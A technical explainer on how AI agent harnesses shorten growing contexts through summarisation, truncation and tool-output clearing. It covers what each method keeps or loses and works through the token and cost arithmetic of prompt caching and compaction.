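# Context compaction and retrieval-based memory in AI agents: accuracy, cost and the build-up of errors

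## Why an agent's context grows and what can be done about it

An AI agent is a language model that a program calls repeatedly. Between calls, the program carries out the actions specified in the model's output. Coding assistants such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code work this way, and so do agents that search the web and write research reports. The program, known as the harness or scaffold, builds each input, runs the tools and manages the history.

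The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the harness must send it any information it needs about the task so far. The text that the harness sends is called the context, and it gets longer with every action. An agent that works for hours produces more text than its model can take in at once, and often more than its owner wants to pay for at every step. Developers respond by shortening the history (compaction), by storing it elsewhere and looking up pieces when the agent needs them (retrieval), or by doing both. Any of these approaches can leave the agent without information it needs.

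### Tokens, the context window and the loop

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. About 500 pages of text come to 200,000 tokens, according to Anthropic's *How large is the Claude API's context window?*. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one call. Everything counts towards it: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the descriptions of the available tools, the user's messages, the model's earlier replies, the results of its actions and the new reply. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives 1 million tokens for the company's recent models and 200,000 for older ones, and OpenAI's *Compare models* lists 1,050,000 for OpenAI's most capable model.

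Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex fills this window. The harness sends the model the instructions, the tool definitions and the user's message. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running a shell command. If it returns a request, the harness runs the command, appends the request and the output to the input, and sends the whole input again. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer. The user's next message restarts it, with the entire earlier conversation included in the input. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, found the same core design in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, OpenCode and Goose, and note that one user message can set off dozens of calls.

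### A small task, call by call

Anthropic's *Explore the context window* works through a small bug fix in Claude Code: users of a web application get an error after their login refreshes. Its token counts are representative figures for teaching, not measurements. Before the user types anything the context already holds 7,850 tokens, of which 4,200 are the system prompt and 1,800 are a file of notes about the project. The user's request adds 45. If the model bundles its actions so that the job takes five calls, the context grows like this:

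| Call | Tokens sent | What the model does | Tokens added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,895 | Asks to read two source files | 3,880 |
| 2 | 11,775 | Asks to read two more files and search the code | 4,290 |
| 3 | 16,065 | Explains the bug, edits the code, adds a test | 2,020 |
| 4 | 18,085 | Asks to run the tests | 1,200 |
| 5 | 19,285 | Writes a short summary for the user | 400 |

The session ends at 19,685 tokens. Of the 11,835 tokens added after start-up, about 8,700 are file contents, search results and test output. The harness has sent about 73,000 tokens in total, because it sent the early material five times. Many published figures for agents are cumulative totals like this. A session can use millions of tokens without coming near the context window limit, which applies to each call separately.

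Measured runs show the same pattern on a larger scale. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. These tasks used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code, and input accounted for most of the difference. In the software-agent runs behind *AttnCompress* (2026), tool results made up 62.6% of the context, the model's actions 24.8%, its written reasoning 8.6% and the task description 4%. The pattern is not limited to benchmarks, though they might exaggerate it. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied sessions with real users and newer models in *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, and found that tool results again took the largest share and kept growing.

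So tool results are the obvious thing to cut, and some of them are waste. Bai and colleagues found that the more expensive runs on a given problem repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. But tool results mix text that can be shortened with details that must stay exact. In preliminary experiments, He and colleagues could compress prose and code heavily, but changing a single character in a file path or an identifier could make a later action fail.

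### The prompt cache

Although everything is sent again at each step, the provider usually does not have to process it all again, which keeps the cost far lower. As a model processes a token, it computes intermediate values, called key-value states, that it uses again when processing later tokens. A provider can keep these states for the prefix, the unchanged beginning of an input, and load them at the next call. OpenAI explains in its developer documentation that it stores the states, not the tokens themselves.

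The agent loop suits this arrangement because each input is the previous one with something added at the end. In the bug fix, call 2 begins with the 7,895 tokens of call 1, so the provider loads their stored states and processes only the 3,880 new tokens. Over the five calls, about 53,800 of the 73,000 tokens are cached reads, even if the cache starts empty. The remaining 19,300 are cache writes, which the provider processes for the first time and stores. Providers price reads and writes differently. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a cached read on Claude Fable 5.2 costs a fortieth of the ordinary input price, and a write costs a quarter more than ordinary input.

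Caching saves more computation as the session gets longer. Suppose every call adds *k* tokens. Without a cache, the model processes *k* + 2*k* + … + *nk* = *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 input tokens over *n* calls, which grows with the square of *n*. With a cache, it processes *kn*. Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Break the Cache*, compared the two conditions in over 500 web-research sessions with models from three providers and found that caching cut the cost by 41 to 80%. Most of that saving came from a 10,000-token system prompt that never changed, so the figure would differ for an agent with short instructions and a long history.

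Caching depends on an exact match. A token's states depend on the tokens before it, so a change at one point forces the model to process everything after that point again. Suppose that before call 5 the harness deletes the first file the agent read, which is 2,400 tokens long. The input shrinks from 19,285 tokens to 16,885, but only the first 7,895 still match the cache. The model has to process the other 8,990, compared with 1,200 if the file had stayed. Compaction has the same effect on a larger scale. Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026), which documents an open coding agent, explains that even the recent messages Pi keeps word for word need processing again, because they now follow a summary instead of the original history.

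Harness developers therefore avoid changing earlier text. When the user changes a permission or the working directory mid-session, Codex appends a message about the change and leaves the earlier message as it was. Bolin also reports an early bug in which Codex caused cache misses by listing its external tools in an inconsistent order. Cache entries also expire after going unused for between five minutes and 24 hours, depending on the provider and the settings.

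### Three reasons to shorten a context

The most obvious problem with a growing context is the hard limit. If an input is longer than the window, the provider rejects it and the agent cannot continue. Caching doesn't help, because cached tokens still count toward the limit. How soon an agent reaches the limit varies widely. The bug fix above fills about 2% of a million-token window, and a user could ask for about eighty fixes of that size in one session before reaching the limit. In a 200,000-token window, about sixteen would fit.

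A longer context also costs more money, because the provider charges for every token in it at every call, though at a reduced rate for cached tokens. A file that the agent opened at the start and never needed again keeps costing money until the session ends or the harness removes it. These charges are small but numerous. When Bai and colleagues broke down the cost of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs, cached reads were the largest item at every stage of the work, in dollars as well as in tokens. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a review of several studies. Deleting old text makes later calls cheaper, but it makes the next call more expensive.

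The last reason is context rot, the fall in a model's accuracy as its context grows, even when the information it needs is present. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* attributes it to training data with more short texts than long ones, and to the way a model relates every token to every other, which makes *n*² pairs for *n* tokens. This is an explanation from engineers, not an experimental result, and they describe the decline as gradual. Tirmazi and colleagues use the term "effective context window" for the length beyond which the loss of quality is no longer acceptable, and say that it is often much smaller than the official one. Context rot is also the easiest of these pressures to miss, because the provider returns no error message and the agent's work only gets somewhat worse.

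### Three responses

Compaction replaces the earlier history with something shorter. The most common form is summarisation, in which a model writes a summary that replaces the conversation. A harness can also clear old tool results while keeping the record of the actions, or truncate the history by dropping whole messages, usually the oldest. Anthropic's worked example assumes a summary 12% as long as the conversation it replaces. At that ratio, compacting the bug-fix session at its end would reduce the context from 19,685 tokens to about 8,800, most of it start-up material.

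After a compaction, the model no longer receives the discarded text, even though the harness usually keeps the full transcript on disk. Tirmazi and colleagues illustrate the risk with an agent that has found an error in a Python file, patched it and run the tests, whose long output triggers a compaction. If the shortened context drops the test output, the agent has no record of what failed, and if it drops the decision about the patch, the agent may lose track of the fix it had already chosen. Writing a fresh summary from the complete transcript before every call would avoid summarizing earlier summaries, but it is too slow to be practical. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that writing a 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history would take about 26 minutes each time.

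Retrieval keeps material outside the context and lets the agent fetch passages from it. MemGPT (2023), an early design of this kind for agents, was based on virtual memory, the technique by which an operating system moves data between main memory and disk. The store may be a database of past messages or simply a folder. An agent can keep a file path or a saved query and load the contents only when it needs them, or it can write notes to a file and read them later. Anthropic's engineers describe an agent playing Pokémon that kept tallies over thousands of game steps and used its own notes to resume its plans after each context reset. Unlike compaction, retrieval requires the agent to recognise that something is missing before it can look for it. The search also takes time, and the results are added to the context like any other tool result.

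The remaining option is to keep everything and use a model with a larger window. Nothing gets lost, the cache stays intact, and this may well be the best choice for a task that fits comfortably. But a larger window only raises the hard limit. The agent still has to re-read its whole history at every call, which costs money, and Anthropic's engineers expect irrelevant material to be a problem for windows of every size for the foreseeable future.

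In practice, harnesses mix these methods. Claude Code loads a project's main instruction file at the start, finds other files by searching for them, and compacts the context when the window fills up. It can also keep bulky material out of the main context by handing research to a subagent, a second agent with its own context. In the worked example, the subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token report. The main agent then depends on that report much as it would on a summary.

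### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about these methods comes from several kinds of source, each suited to different questions. Design documents and source code show what a harness does, such as when it compacts and what it keeps, but not how well the agent works afterwards. Cost estimates based on prices and token counts go wrong if an agent takes extra steps to recover information it has lost. Theory can prove limits that hold for every possible compactor, though only in a simplified setting; Tirmazi and colleagues analyse a single compaction followed by a question. Logs of real sessions and incident reports show what happens in ordinary use, but it is hard to tell what caused a failure because nobody has rerun the same session without the compaction. Controlled experiments make that comparison, on tasks that may be tidier than real work and with models that are soon replaced by newer ones.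 Training studies test whether a model can learn to manage its own context. A gain there shows that better compaction is possible, but not how well the compactors in today's products perform.

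## How agent harnesses shorten a conversation

Harnesses differ in how they summarise a conversation, clear old tool results and drop messages. Their documentation and source code show when each harness shortens the conversation, how much recent material it leaves unchanged and its instructions for what the summary should keep. Those choices determine whether a sentence from early in the session reaches later model calls word for word, in paraphrase or not at all.

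### Summarisation, step by step

A compaction starts when the token count crosses a threshold. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual threshold at 90 to 95% of the context window. It has to be lower than the full window because the summarising call needs room for both the history it will replace and the summary it writes. OpenAI's compaction endpoint likewise requires the conversation to fit in the model's window when the developer submits it. In a million-token window, the usual threshold is at least 900,000 tokens, and some users prefer to compact sooner. Anthropic describes a Claude Code command that can start compaction at 500,000 tokens, for example.

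Harnesses check the token count at different moments. Pi waits until the agent has finished answering the user's message, because until then each call can reuse the cached history. It compacts earlier only if the context overflows, as Earendil explains. The Codex loop that Tirmazi and colleagues outline checks before every model call, so it can compact in the middle of a job. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes what happens in the company's SDK, a code library for developers, when compaction begins before the result of a tool call has arrived. The library deletes the model's request for the tool call before summarising, and the model has to make it again afterwards.

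The same library can also overcount tokens and compact the conversation far too early. It adds up all the tokens the provider reports, and after a web search on Anthropic's servers that total includes several internal calls. In Anthropic's example, the library counts 334,400 tokens for a context that may hold only 63,000.

Once the conversation crosses the threshold, the harness sends the history and a fixed prompt to a model. Codex sends the entire conversation. Anthropic's SDK adds the prompt to the conversation as if the user had typed it. Pi makes a separate request that includes the older messages as text to summarise, with its own system prompt defining the model as a summarising assistant and not a coding assistant. Because this request doesn't build on the running conversation, a developer can send it to a cheaper model at no extra cost. Anthropic's SDK and Inspect, the UK AI Security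 Institute's software for evaluating models, also let the developer choose a different model for the summary.

The summary then replaces the history. The next input consists of the system prompt, the tool definitions and the summary, and some harnesses also include recent messages. In one Anthropic example, a session of more than 50 exchanges shrinks from nearly 100,000 tokens to between 2,000 and 3,000, or about 2–3% of its original length, compared with 12% in the company's bug-fix example.

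A summary that short cannot hold the exact text the agent was just working with, so some harnesses keep the latest messages unchanged. Pi keeps about 20,000 tokens of them by default, which Earendil equates to roughly 5 to 20 turns. Claude Code instead re-reads up to five files right after a compaction, choosing the most recently changed of those the agent has read or edited. If a file is over 5,000 tokens, it restores only the path. The four source files in the bug-fix session are all smaller than that, so they would return in full and add about 6,900 tokens to the 8,800 left after the summary. That would undo most of the saving, because the session was under 20,000 tokens to begin with.

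The agent then resumes work, and the context grows until it reaches the threshold again. The history now begins with the first summary, so the new summary covers that summary and everything since. According to Tirmazi and colleagues, Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI, OpenCode, Goose and Cursor all build on earlier summaries in this way. Inspect looks for an existing summary and summarises only from that point on. If the first summary omitted something, later ones can't restore it unless the agent has come across it again in the meantime. After a compaction, Codex warns users that long threads and repeated compactions can make the model less accurate.

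### What the prompts ask the model to keep

The prompt in Salle and colleagues' OpenCode runs lists six things:

- what the agent has done
- what it is working on
- which files it is changing
- what comes next
- the user's requests, constraints and preferences that should persist
- important technical decisions, with the reasons for them

It asks for a summary that is both detailed and concise, without setting a length.

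Anthropic's SDK has a longer prompt with five headings: task overview, current state, important discoveries, next steps and context to preserve. The user's constraints go under the first heading, and the user's preferences and any promises made to the user go under the last. The summary should also include which approaches failed and why. When in doubt, the model should include whatever would prevent duplicate work or repeated mistakes. This favours facts about the work over rules for doing it, since forgetting a rule rarely causes duplicate work. Inspect's default prompt covers the same five topics, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*.

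Other prompts are less strict about instructions. Pi's prompt has sections for the goal, progress and key decisions. Gemini CLI's prompt calls for a snapshot in XML, a format with labelled fields. According to Anthropic, a Claude Code summary contains the user's requests and intent, technical concepts, files with important code snippets, errors and their fixes, pending tasks and current work. Anthropic's *Compaction*, as of May 2026, gives the default prompt for the company's compaction service. That prompt is a single paragraph that calls for anything helpful, such as "the state, next steps, learnings etc.", and does not mention constraints.

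Developers can change these prompts, though the effect differs between systems. In Anthropic's service, custom instructions replace the default prompt, so a developer who asks only for a focus on code snippets also removes the default request for next steps. Inspect inserts extra instructions into its default prompt, so the original requests remain. In Claude Code, users can start a compaction manually and name a focus, such as the bug they are fixing.

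All of these are requests to a model, which may leave out something the prompt explicitly names. The summary's format determines whether a user can check it for omissions. Pi stores the summary as plain text, so the user can read it and can also continue with another company's model. OpenAI's service returns an encrypted item that only its own systems can interpret, so the user has to ask the model or watch what it does to find out whether a rule was kept.

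### Truncation and tool-output clearing

Truncation is fast and free because it needs no model. TanStack's *Compaction* documents a library for web developers that, by default, drops the oldest messages and leaves a short marker in their place. One sample configuration truncates the conversation when it reaches 100,000 tokens and keeps the latest 40,000. Tirmazi and colleagues describe two modes in OpenAI's Assistants API. One keeps a fixed number of recent messages, and the other drops messages from the middle until the rest fits.

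Inspect's version keeps 80% of the conversation's messages by default, as well as all system messages and the input messages that set the task. Each further compaction removes more of the oldest messages. Because the rule counts messages and not tokens, the number of tokens it frees is unpredictable. Removing the oldest fifth of the conversation frees very few tokens if those messages are short.

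Tool-output clearing is more selective. According to Salle and colleagues, OpenCode's harness works backwards through the history after each of the agent's turns. It keeps the latest exchange with the user, as well as 40,000 tokens of recent tool output. It replaces older results with the placeholder "[Old tool result content cleared]" but keeps the tool's name and the call's arguments, so the history still shows that the model read a certain file. The harness clears results only if doing so would free at least 20,000 tokens.

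Suppose a session holds 55,000 tokens of tool output outside the latest exchange. OpenCode protects the newest 40,000, and the other 15,000 fall short of its minimum for clearing, so it clears nothing. At 65,000 tokens, it clears the oldest 25,000. About 20,000 tokens of new output must then build up before it clears again. Anthropic offers a similar minimum as an option in its service, because each clearing invalidates the cache and a small one may not be worth the cost.

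Anthropic's service decides which tool results to keep by counting tool calls, whereas OpenCode counts tokens. By default, Anthropic's service starts clearing when the input exceeds 100,000 tokens and keeps the results of the last three calls. Three short search results can therefore cause it to clear a long file that the agent is still editing, while it would keep three enormous logs. Developers can exempt particular tools from clearing. Inspect also keeps three results by default, but first removes the model's written reasoning from all except the latest turn.

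Anthropic describes the cleared results as ones the agent can fetch again, which is true of an unchanged file but not of a web page that has changed or the output of a test run on code the agent has since edited. The context also still grows despite clearing, because the calls and the model's replies keep accumulating. In the *AttnCompress* runs, tool results made up less than two-thirds of the context, so clearing all of them would have left more than a third in place. OpenCode and Claude Code therefore combine clearing with summarisation.

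### Eight systems compared

The table lists the main designs. The entries for Codex (version 0.125.0) and Gemini CLI are based on Tirmazi and colleagues, and the OpenCode entry also draws on Salle and colleagues. The rest come from the developers' documentation. Inspect's defaults and Anthropic's 150,000-token default date from May 2026. A newer Anthropic guide confirms the 50,000-token minimum.

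| System | Trigger | Method | Kept or restored word for word | Original history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | A token threshold for each model, below its window | Summary | System prompt, tool definitions | Stored transcript |
| Claude Code | Near the limit, or at a count the user sets | Compresses large tool outputs, then summarises | System prompt, main instruction file, up to five recent files | Stored transcript |
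| Gemini CLI | A configurable share of the window | Summary in XML | System prompt, tool definitions | Stored transcript |
| OpenCode | After each turn for clearing; near the limit for a summary | Clearing and summary | System prompt; when clearing, also all messages and 40,000 tokens of tool output | Stored transcript |
| Pi | After a turn near the limit, on overflow, or by command | Summary of older messages | System prompt, tool definitions, about 20,000 recent tokens | Session record, with the summary added |
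| Inspect | 90% of the window | The provider's service if there is one, otherwise a summary; clearing and truncation are optional | System messages; in its own summaries and truncation, also the task messages | Full history in the agent's program |
| OpenAI service | A threshold the developer sets, or on request | Encrypted item | Some earlier items | The developer's copy |
| Anthropic service | 150,000 tokens by default and at least 50,000, or on request | Readable summary | Recent turns, if the developer arranges it | The developer's copy |

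The last column's entries for the first four systems are based on a general statement by Tirmazi and colleagues about deployed agents. A stored transcript helps only if the agent can find it. Salle and colleagues built a variant of OpenCode that saves the full history to a file before each compaction and gives the path in the summary, so the agent can retrieve the discarded text. If the agent has a memory tool, Inspect and Anthropic's clearing service warn the model before removing anything so that it can save important details to a file.

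Accounts of Codex do not quite agree. Tirmazi and colleagues found that it uses the same summarising procedure for every model, whether the model runs on a provider's servers or on the user's own machine. Vercel, whose gateway relays requests to model providers, says that Codex automatically calls OpenAI's compaction service, which would produce the encrypted item instead of a readable summary. The two descriptions may refer to different versions or settings.

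Developers using the providers' services also have some choice about when to compact. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends compaction on request over a fixed threshold wherever both are available, even though the threshold takes only one line of configuration. A program that requests compaction itself can do so at a natural break, such as after each batch of customer-support tickets. It can also let the agent keep working while the model writes the summary, then swap the summary in when it arrives.

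### One session, three methods

An invented session of twelve messages shows how the methods differ. A user asks an agent to repair a nightly import of customer records and tells it not to change the database schema (the structure of the tables). The fifth message is a long log, and one line shows that the import failed because the customer ID 00417-B has seven characters and its column allows six. The system prompt and tool definitions are separate from these messages, and every method keeps them.

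The truncation rule keeps the last six messages. The clearing rule is Anthropic's default, which keeps the last three tool results.

| Message | Content | Tokens | After truncation | After clearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The task and the rule about the schema | 30 | Gone | Kept |
| 2 | Call to read the import script | 70 | Gone | Kept |
| 3 | The script | 21,000 | Gone | Placeholder |
| 4 | Call to run the import | 80 | Gone | Kept |
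| 5 | The log with the decisive error | 34,000 | Gone | Placeholder |
| 6 | Remark that an ID is too long, and a call to read the validation code | 120 | Gone | Kept |
| 7 | The validation code | 15,000 | Kept | Kept |
| 8 | Call to search for the code that creates IDs | 90 | Kept | Kept |
| 9 | Search results | 12,000 | Kept | Kept |
| 10 | Call to run the tests | 60 | Kept | Kept |
| 11 | Test output | 19,000 | Kept | Kept |
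| 12 | Statement that the agent will now write the fix | 100 | Kept | Kept |
| | **Total** | **101,550** | **46,250** | **about 46,600** |

The two shortened contexts are almost the same size, but after truncation the agent has lost the task, the rule and the error. It still has 46,000 tokens of code and test output and has said it will write a fix, but its context no longer describes the problem. Inspect's gentler truncation would work better here. It would keep message 1 because that message sets the task, and drop only the next two or three messages. The error text would remain after this compaction, but a few more would remove it.

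Clearing leaves the task and the rule intact. The log is gone, but message 6 still records that an ID was too long. It doesn't identify the ID, so an agent that needs that detail must run the import again and take in another 34,000 tokens. A token budget like OpenCode's would have the same result, since messages 7, 9 and 11 already hold more than 40,000 tokens of tool output.

With summarisation, the outcome depends on what the model includes. A plausible summary might report that the task is to repair the nightly customer import, that the agent has read the script and the validation code and run the tests, that the import fails because a customer ID is too long for its column, and that the next step is to write the fix. All of this is correct, but it leaves out the rule about the schema, and the obvious fix, widening the column, changes the schema. Including the rule would have added only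 a handful of tokens. Pi keeps recent messages, but that would not help here, because the 20,000 tokens it keeps reach back only to message 10, and both the rule and the error come earlier.

Combining the methods can also lose information that either method alone would have kept. If a harness clears the log and later summarises the same history, the compactor receives a placeholder instead of the error, so the summary can at best repeat the vague remark in message 6.

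### Why it matters where an instruction is stored

The rule in the example was at risk because the user typed it into the conversation, and the harness compacts only the conversation's messages. It would have been safe in the system prompt, which the harness resends with every call.

Some instructions that come from files survive compaction in full, and others do not. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the harness rereads the project's main instruction file from disk after a compaction and restores it in full. Rules for particular folders or file types enter the message history when the agent opens a matching file, so compaction summarises them away with everything else. Two such rule files, of 380 and 290 tokens, entered the history this way in the bug-fix session. They load again when the agent next reads or edits a matching file, which limits the harm, since such a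 rule usually concerns only those files. If a rule must always apply, Anthropic advises moving it to the main file.

Claude Code also has skills, which are files of instructions for a particular kind of job. It restores the skills the agent has used, but only up to 5,000 tokens for each and 25,000 in total. If a skill exceeds its limit, the harness cuts off the end, so an important warning there may be lost. If the skills together exceed the total, it drops the least recently used ones first.

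Whether an instruction given in the conversation survives compaction may depend on the harness. ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch, puts three rules against cheating in the first user message. In Salle and colleagues' OpenCode runs, the agent continues after a compaction with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to carry on, so the rules remain only if the summary repeats them. Going by UK AISI's description, Inspect would keep these rules unchanged, because it preserves the messages that set the task. An instruction that a user adds halfway through the work would probably not count as one of those messages.

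How compaction is triggered can also affect what it preserves. In OpenAI's service, a developer can give the model a new tool mid-conversation. If compaction then starts automatically at the threshold, the encrypted item keeps the tool's description, and the model can continue using the tool. If the developer triggers compaction explicitly, the description is lost and the developer has to supply it again.

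Developers can protect chosen text by pinning it, which means keeping it out of the compaction and putting it back word for word afterwards. Anthropic's service supports this with a setting that pauses once the summary is ready, so the developer's program can add particular messages or instructions before the model continues. Some rules don't need to be in the context. Claude Code can run a small program, called a hook, every time the agent edits a file, for example to tidy the formatting. Compaction cannot affect a hook because it is code, not text in the context.

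An instruction can also get lost when the main agent hands work to a subagent. A subagent in Claude Code starts without the conversation history. It receives a rule the user typed to the main agent only if the main agent includes that rule in the assignment.

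## What large contexts cost when most tokens are read from cache

Compaction costs money upfront, for the summary and the new cache writes, and saves a little on every later call. Whether the savings cover that cost depends on how many calls remain and on the price of a cached read, which fell sharply during 2026.

### How re-read tokens add up

Suppose a session starts with *c* tokens of instructions and tool definitions, and every call adds *g* tokens of model output and tool results. The first call reads *c* tokens, the second *c* + *g* and the third *c* + 2*g*. Over *n* calls, the total is

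*nc* + *gn*(*n* − 1)/2

(Strictly, the first call writes the *c* tokens to the cache, but the difference is negligible.) The provider charges for each of these reads, so this part of the bill grows with the square of the number of calls.

With *c* = 20,000, *g* = 2,000 and *n* = 200, the session re-reads about 43.8 million tokens. Its context ends at 420,000 tokens, less than half of a million-token window. Suppose the harness compacts whenever the context reaches 120,000 tokens and brings it down to 30,000, which is the fixed start plus a 10,000-token summary. The session then has four compactions, the first after 50 calls and the others at intervals of 45. The ordinary calls re-read 14.1 million tokens and the four summary calls another 480,000. The total is about 14.6 million, a third of the total without compaction.

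Making fewer calls also reduces re-reading. If the same 400,000 tokens arrive over 100 calls instead of 200, the session re-reads 21.8 million tokens and loses no information. exe.dev, which develops a coding agent called Shelley, notes that the cost of cached reads depends on the number of tokens multiplied by the number of calls. In its own data, conversations that reached 100,000 tokens had taken very different numbers of calls to get there. It advises giving the agent a large file in one piece, because an agent that receives only part of a file will fetch the rest anyway, over several calls. Calls can only be reduced so far, since an agent often needs to see one result before it can choose the next action.

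### Current prices

The prices below, in dollars per million tokens, come from Anthropic's *Pricing*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. The write price for Fable 5.2 is calculated by applying Anthropic's standard multiplier to the model's input price.

| Model | Input | Cached read | Read as share of input | Cache write | Output |
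|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 0.20 | 0.025 | 10.00 (5 minutes) | 40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 10.00 (30 minutes) | 40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 5.00 (5 minutes) | 20.00 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3.00 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3.75 (from 12 January 2027) | 15.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 2.50 (5 minutes) | 10.00 |

For all five models, output costs five times as much as input and a short-lived cache write costs 1.25 times as much. The models differ in the read ratio, which is the price of a cached read divided by the price of ordinary input. In October 2025, Anthropic charged a tenth of the input price for cached reads on every model. At the start of September 2026, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported a 75% cut in the cached-read price. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026)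 lists that price as $1.00 on Fable 5 and $0.25 on Fable 5.1. OpenAI reduced its cached-read price from $1.00 on GPT-6 Astra to $0.40 on GPT-6.2 Astra. Assuming a ratio of 0.1 therefore overstates the cost of a long context on these newer models by a factor of two to four.

A cached read costs $0.20 on all three Claude models in the table, although their input prices range from $2 to $8. Moving a long session from Fable 5.2 to Sonnet 5.5 cuts the cost of new text and output to a quarter, but re-reading the history costs the same.

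Some models also carry a surcharge for long inputs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists double the input and cache rates and 1.5 times the output rate for the whole of any request above 272,000 input tokens. The 200-call session would exceed that threshold at its 127th call. From then on it re-reads 25.5 million tokens at double the rate, which raises the charge for cached reads from $43.80 to about $69.30. Google has a similar rule for Gemini 3.1 Pro above 200,000 tokens but lists a single rate for Gemini 4 models. Anthropic used to charge a premium above 200,000 tokens on Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, but dropped it for Claude 4.6 and later models. OpenAI's general price list shows no surcharge for GPT-6.2 Astra, but it also omits the one for GPT-6 Astra, so it is unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra has one.

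A few services charge for keeping text in the cache as well as for reading it. For one of its Flash models, Google charges $0.50 per million tokens per hour until the end of 2026, and double that afterwards. Storing 120,000 tokens for an hour costs 6 cents at the lower rate, about as much as reading them seven times.

### The bill for a 200-call session

The table compares the session's cost with and without the four compactions, assuming that 500 of the 2,000 tokens added per call are the model's own output. The provider charges for these 500 tokens twice, once as output and once as a cache write when the next call sends them back. The table's last column is hypothetical and uses the same base prices with the old read ratio of 0.1.

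| | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra, no surcharge | Same prices, reads at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No compaction** | | | |
| Cached reads | $8.80 | $17.50 | $35.00 |
| Cache writes | $4.20 | $4.20 | $4.20 |
| Output | $4.00 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Total | $17.00 | $25.70 | $43.20 |
| **Four compactions** | | | |
| Cached reads | $2.90 | $5.80 | $11.70 |
| Cache writes | $4.60 | $4.60 | $4.60 |
| Output | $5.60 | $5.60 | $5.60 |
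| Total | $13.10 | $16.00 | $21.90 |
| **Saving** | 23% | 38% | 49% |

Compaction removes two-thirds of the re-read tokens in every column, but it saves less money as cached reads get cheaper. On Fable 5.2 it saves $3.90, and the agent has to discard most of its history four times. Doing the same work in 100 calls without compaction would cost about $12.60, slightly less than the compacted session. Without a cache, the original session would cost about $358.

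These totals hold only if the agent with the compacted context needs the same 200 calls. If it has to repeat work, the saving shrinks further. In the twelve-message example, running the import again to recover the lost customer ID would cost 34 cents in cache writes alone on Fable 5.2.

### When a compaction pays for itself

A compaction has three costs: reading the history one last time, writing the summary, and storing the summary in the cache. Each later call then saves the price of reading the tokens that are gone. The number of calls needed to break even is

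(cost of reading the history + cost of writing and storing the summary) / (tokens removed × cached-read price)

If ordinary input costs 1 unit per token and cache reads cost 0.1, the compaction from 120,000 tokens to 30,000 costs 74,500 units: 12,000 to read the history, 50,000 to write a 10,000-token summary and 12,500 to store the summary in the cache. Each later call reads 90,000 fewer tokens and saves 9,000 units, so the compaction recovers its cost after about 8 calls.

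That assumes the summary call can use the cache, which it can if the harness adds the summary prompt to the end of the running conversation, as Anthropic's SDK does. If the harness builds a separate request, as Pi does, the whole history is charged at the ordinary price, and the break-even point moves to about 20 calls. When cached reads are cheaper, a compaction costs almost as much but saves less on each later call, so it takes more calls to break even.

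| Change to the context | Read ratio 0.1 | Read ratio 0.05 | Read ratio 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000-token summary, history read from cache | 8 calls | 15 calls | 29 calls |
| 10,000-token summary, cache missed | 20 calls | 41 calls | 81 calls |
| 3,000-token summary, history read from cache | 3 calls | 5 calls | 9 calls |
| Deleting 50,000 tokens that stand ahead of 100,000 others | 23 calls | 48 calls | 98 calls |

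Whether a compaction saves money depends on how many calls are left in the whole session, because the removed tokens would otherwise have stayed in the context until the end. In the 200-call session, the four compactions leave 150, 105, 60 and 15 calls. On Fable 5.2, a compaction breaks even with 29 calls left, so the last one loses money. If all four summary calls missed the cache, the compactions would together save about 10 cents. The number of remaining calls isn't available to the harness, so it can't reliably avoid compactions that lose money, but a user who knows that a job is nearly done can postpone one if the window has room.

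Sending a separate summary request to a cheaper model can still save money. Reading 120,000 tokens and writing 10,000 costs 34 cents on Sonnet 5.5, and storing the result for Fable 5.2 adds 10 cents, for a total of 44 cents. The same compaction costs 52 cents if Fable 5.2 writes the summary, even with the history in cache. However, the cheaper model's summary may not be as good.

Output tokens cost the most, and on Fable 5.2 they account for 40 of those 52 cents. A 3,000-token summary recovers its cost about three times as fast as a 10,000-token one, so developers have a financial reason to choose the shorter summary, even though it leaves out more.

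By default, Pi keeps 20,000 tokens of recent messages word for word. On Fable 5.2, this would add 20 cents to each compaction, half as much as writing the summary costs.

### The cheapest threshold

The same quantities show roughly where a harness should set its threshold if money were the only concern. Let *K* be the size of the context just after a compaction, *x* the number of tokens it gains before the next one, *r* the read ratio and *F* the cost of writing and storing a summary, with ordinary input again counted as 1 per token. An average call reads *K* + *x*/2 tokens and pays *r* for each. A compaction costs *r*(*K* + *x*) + *F*, which the harness spreads over *x*/*g* calls. A larger *x* makes the reading dearer and the compactions rarer, and the sum is smallest when

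*x* = √(2*g*(*K* + *F*/*r*))

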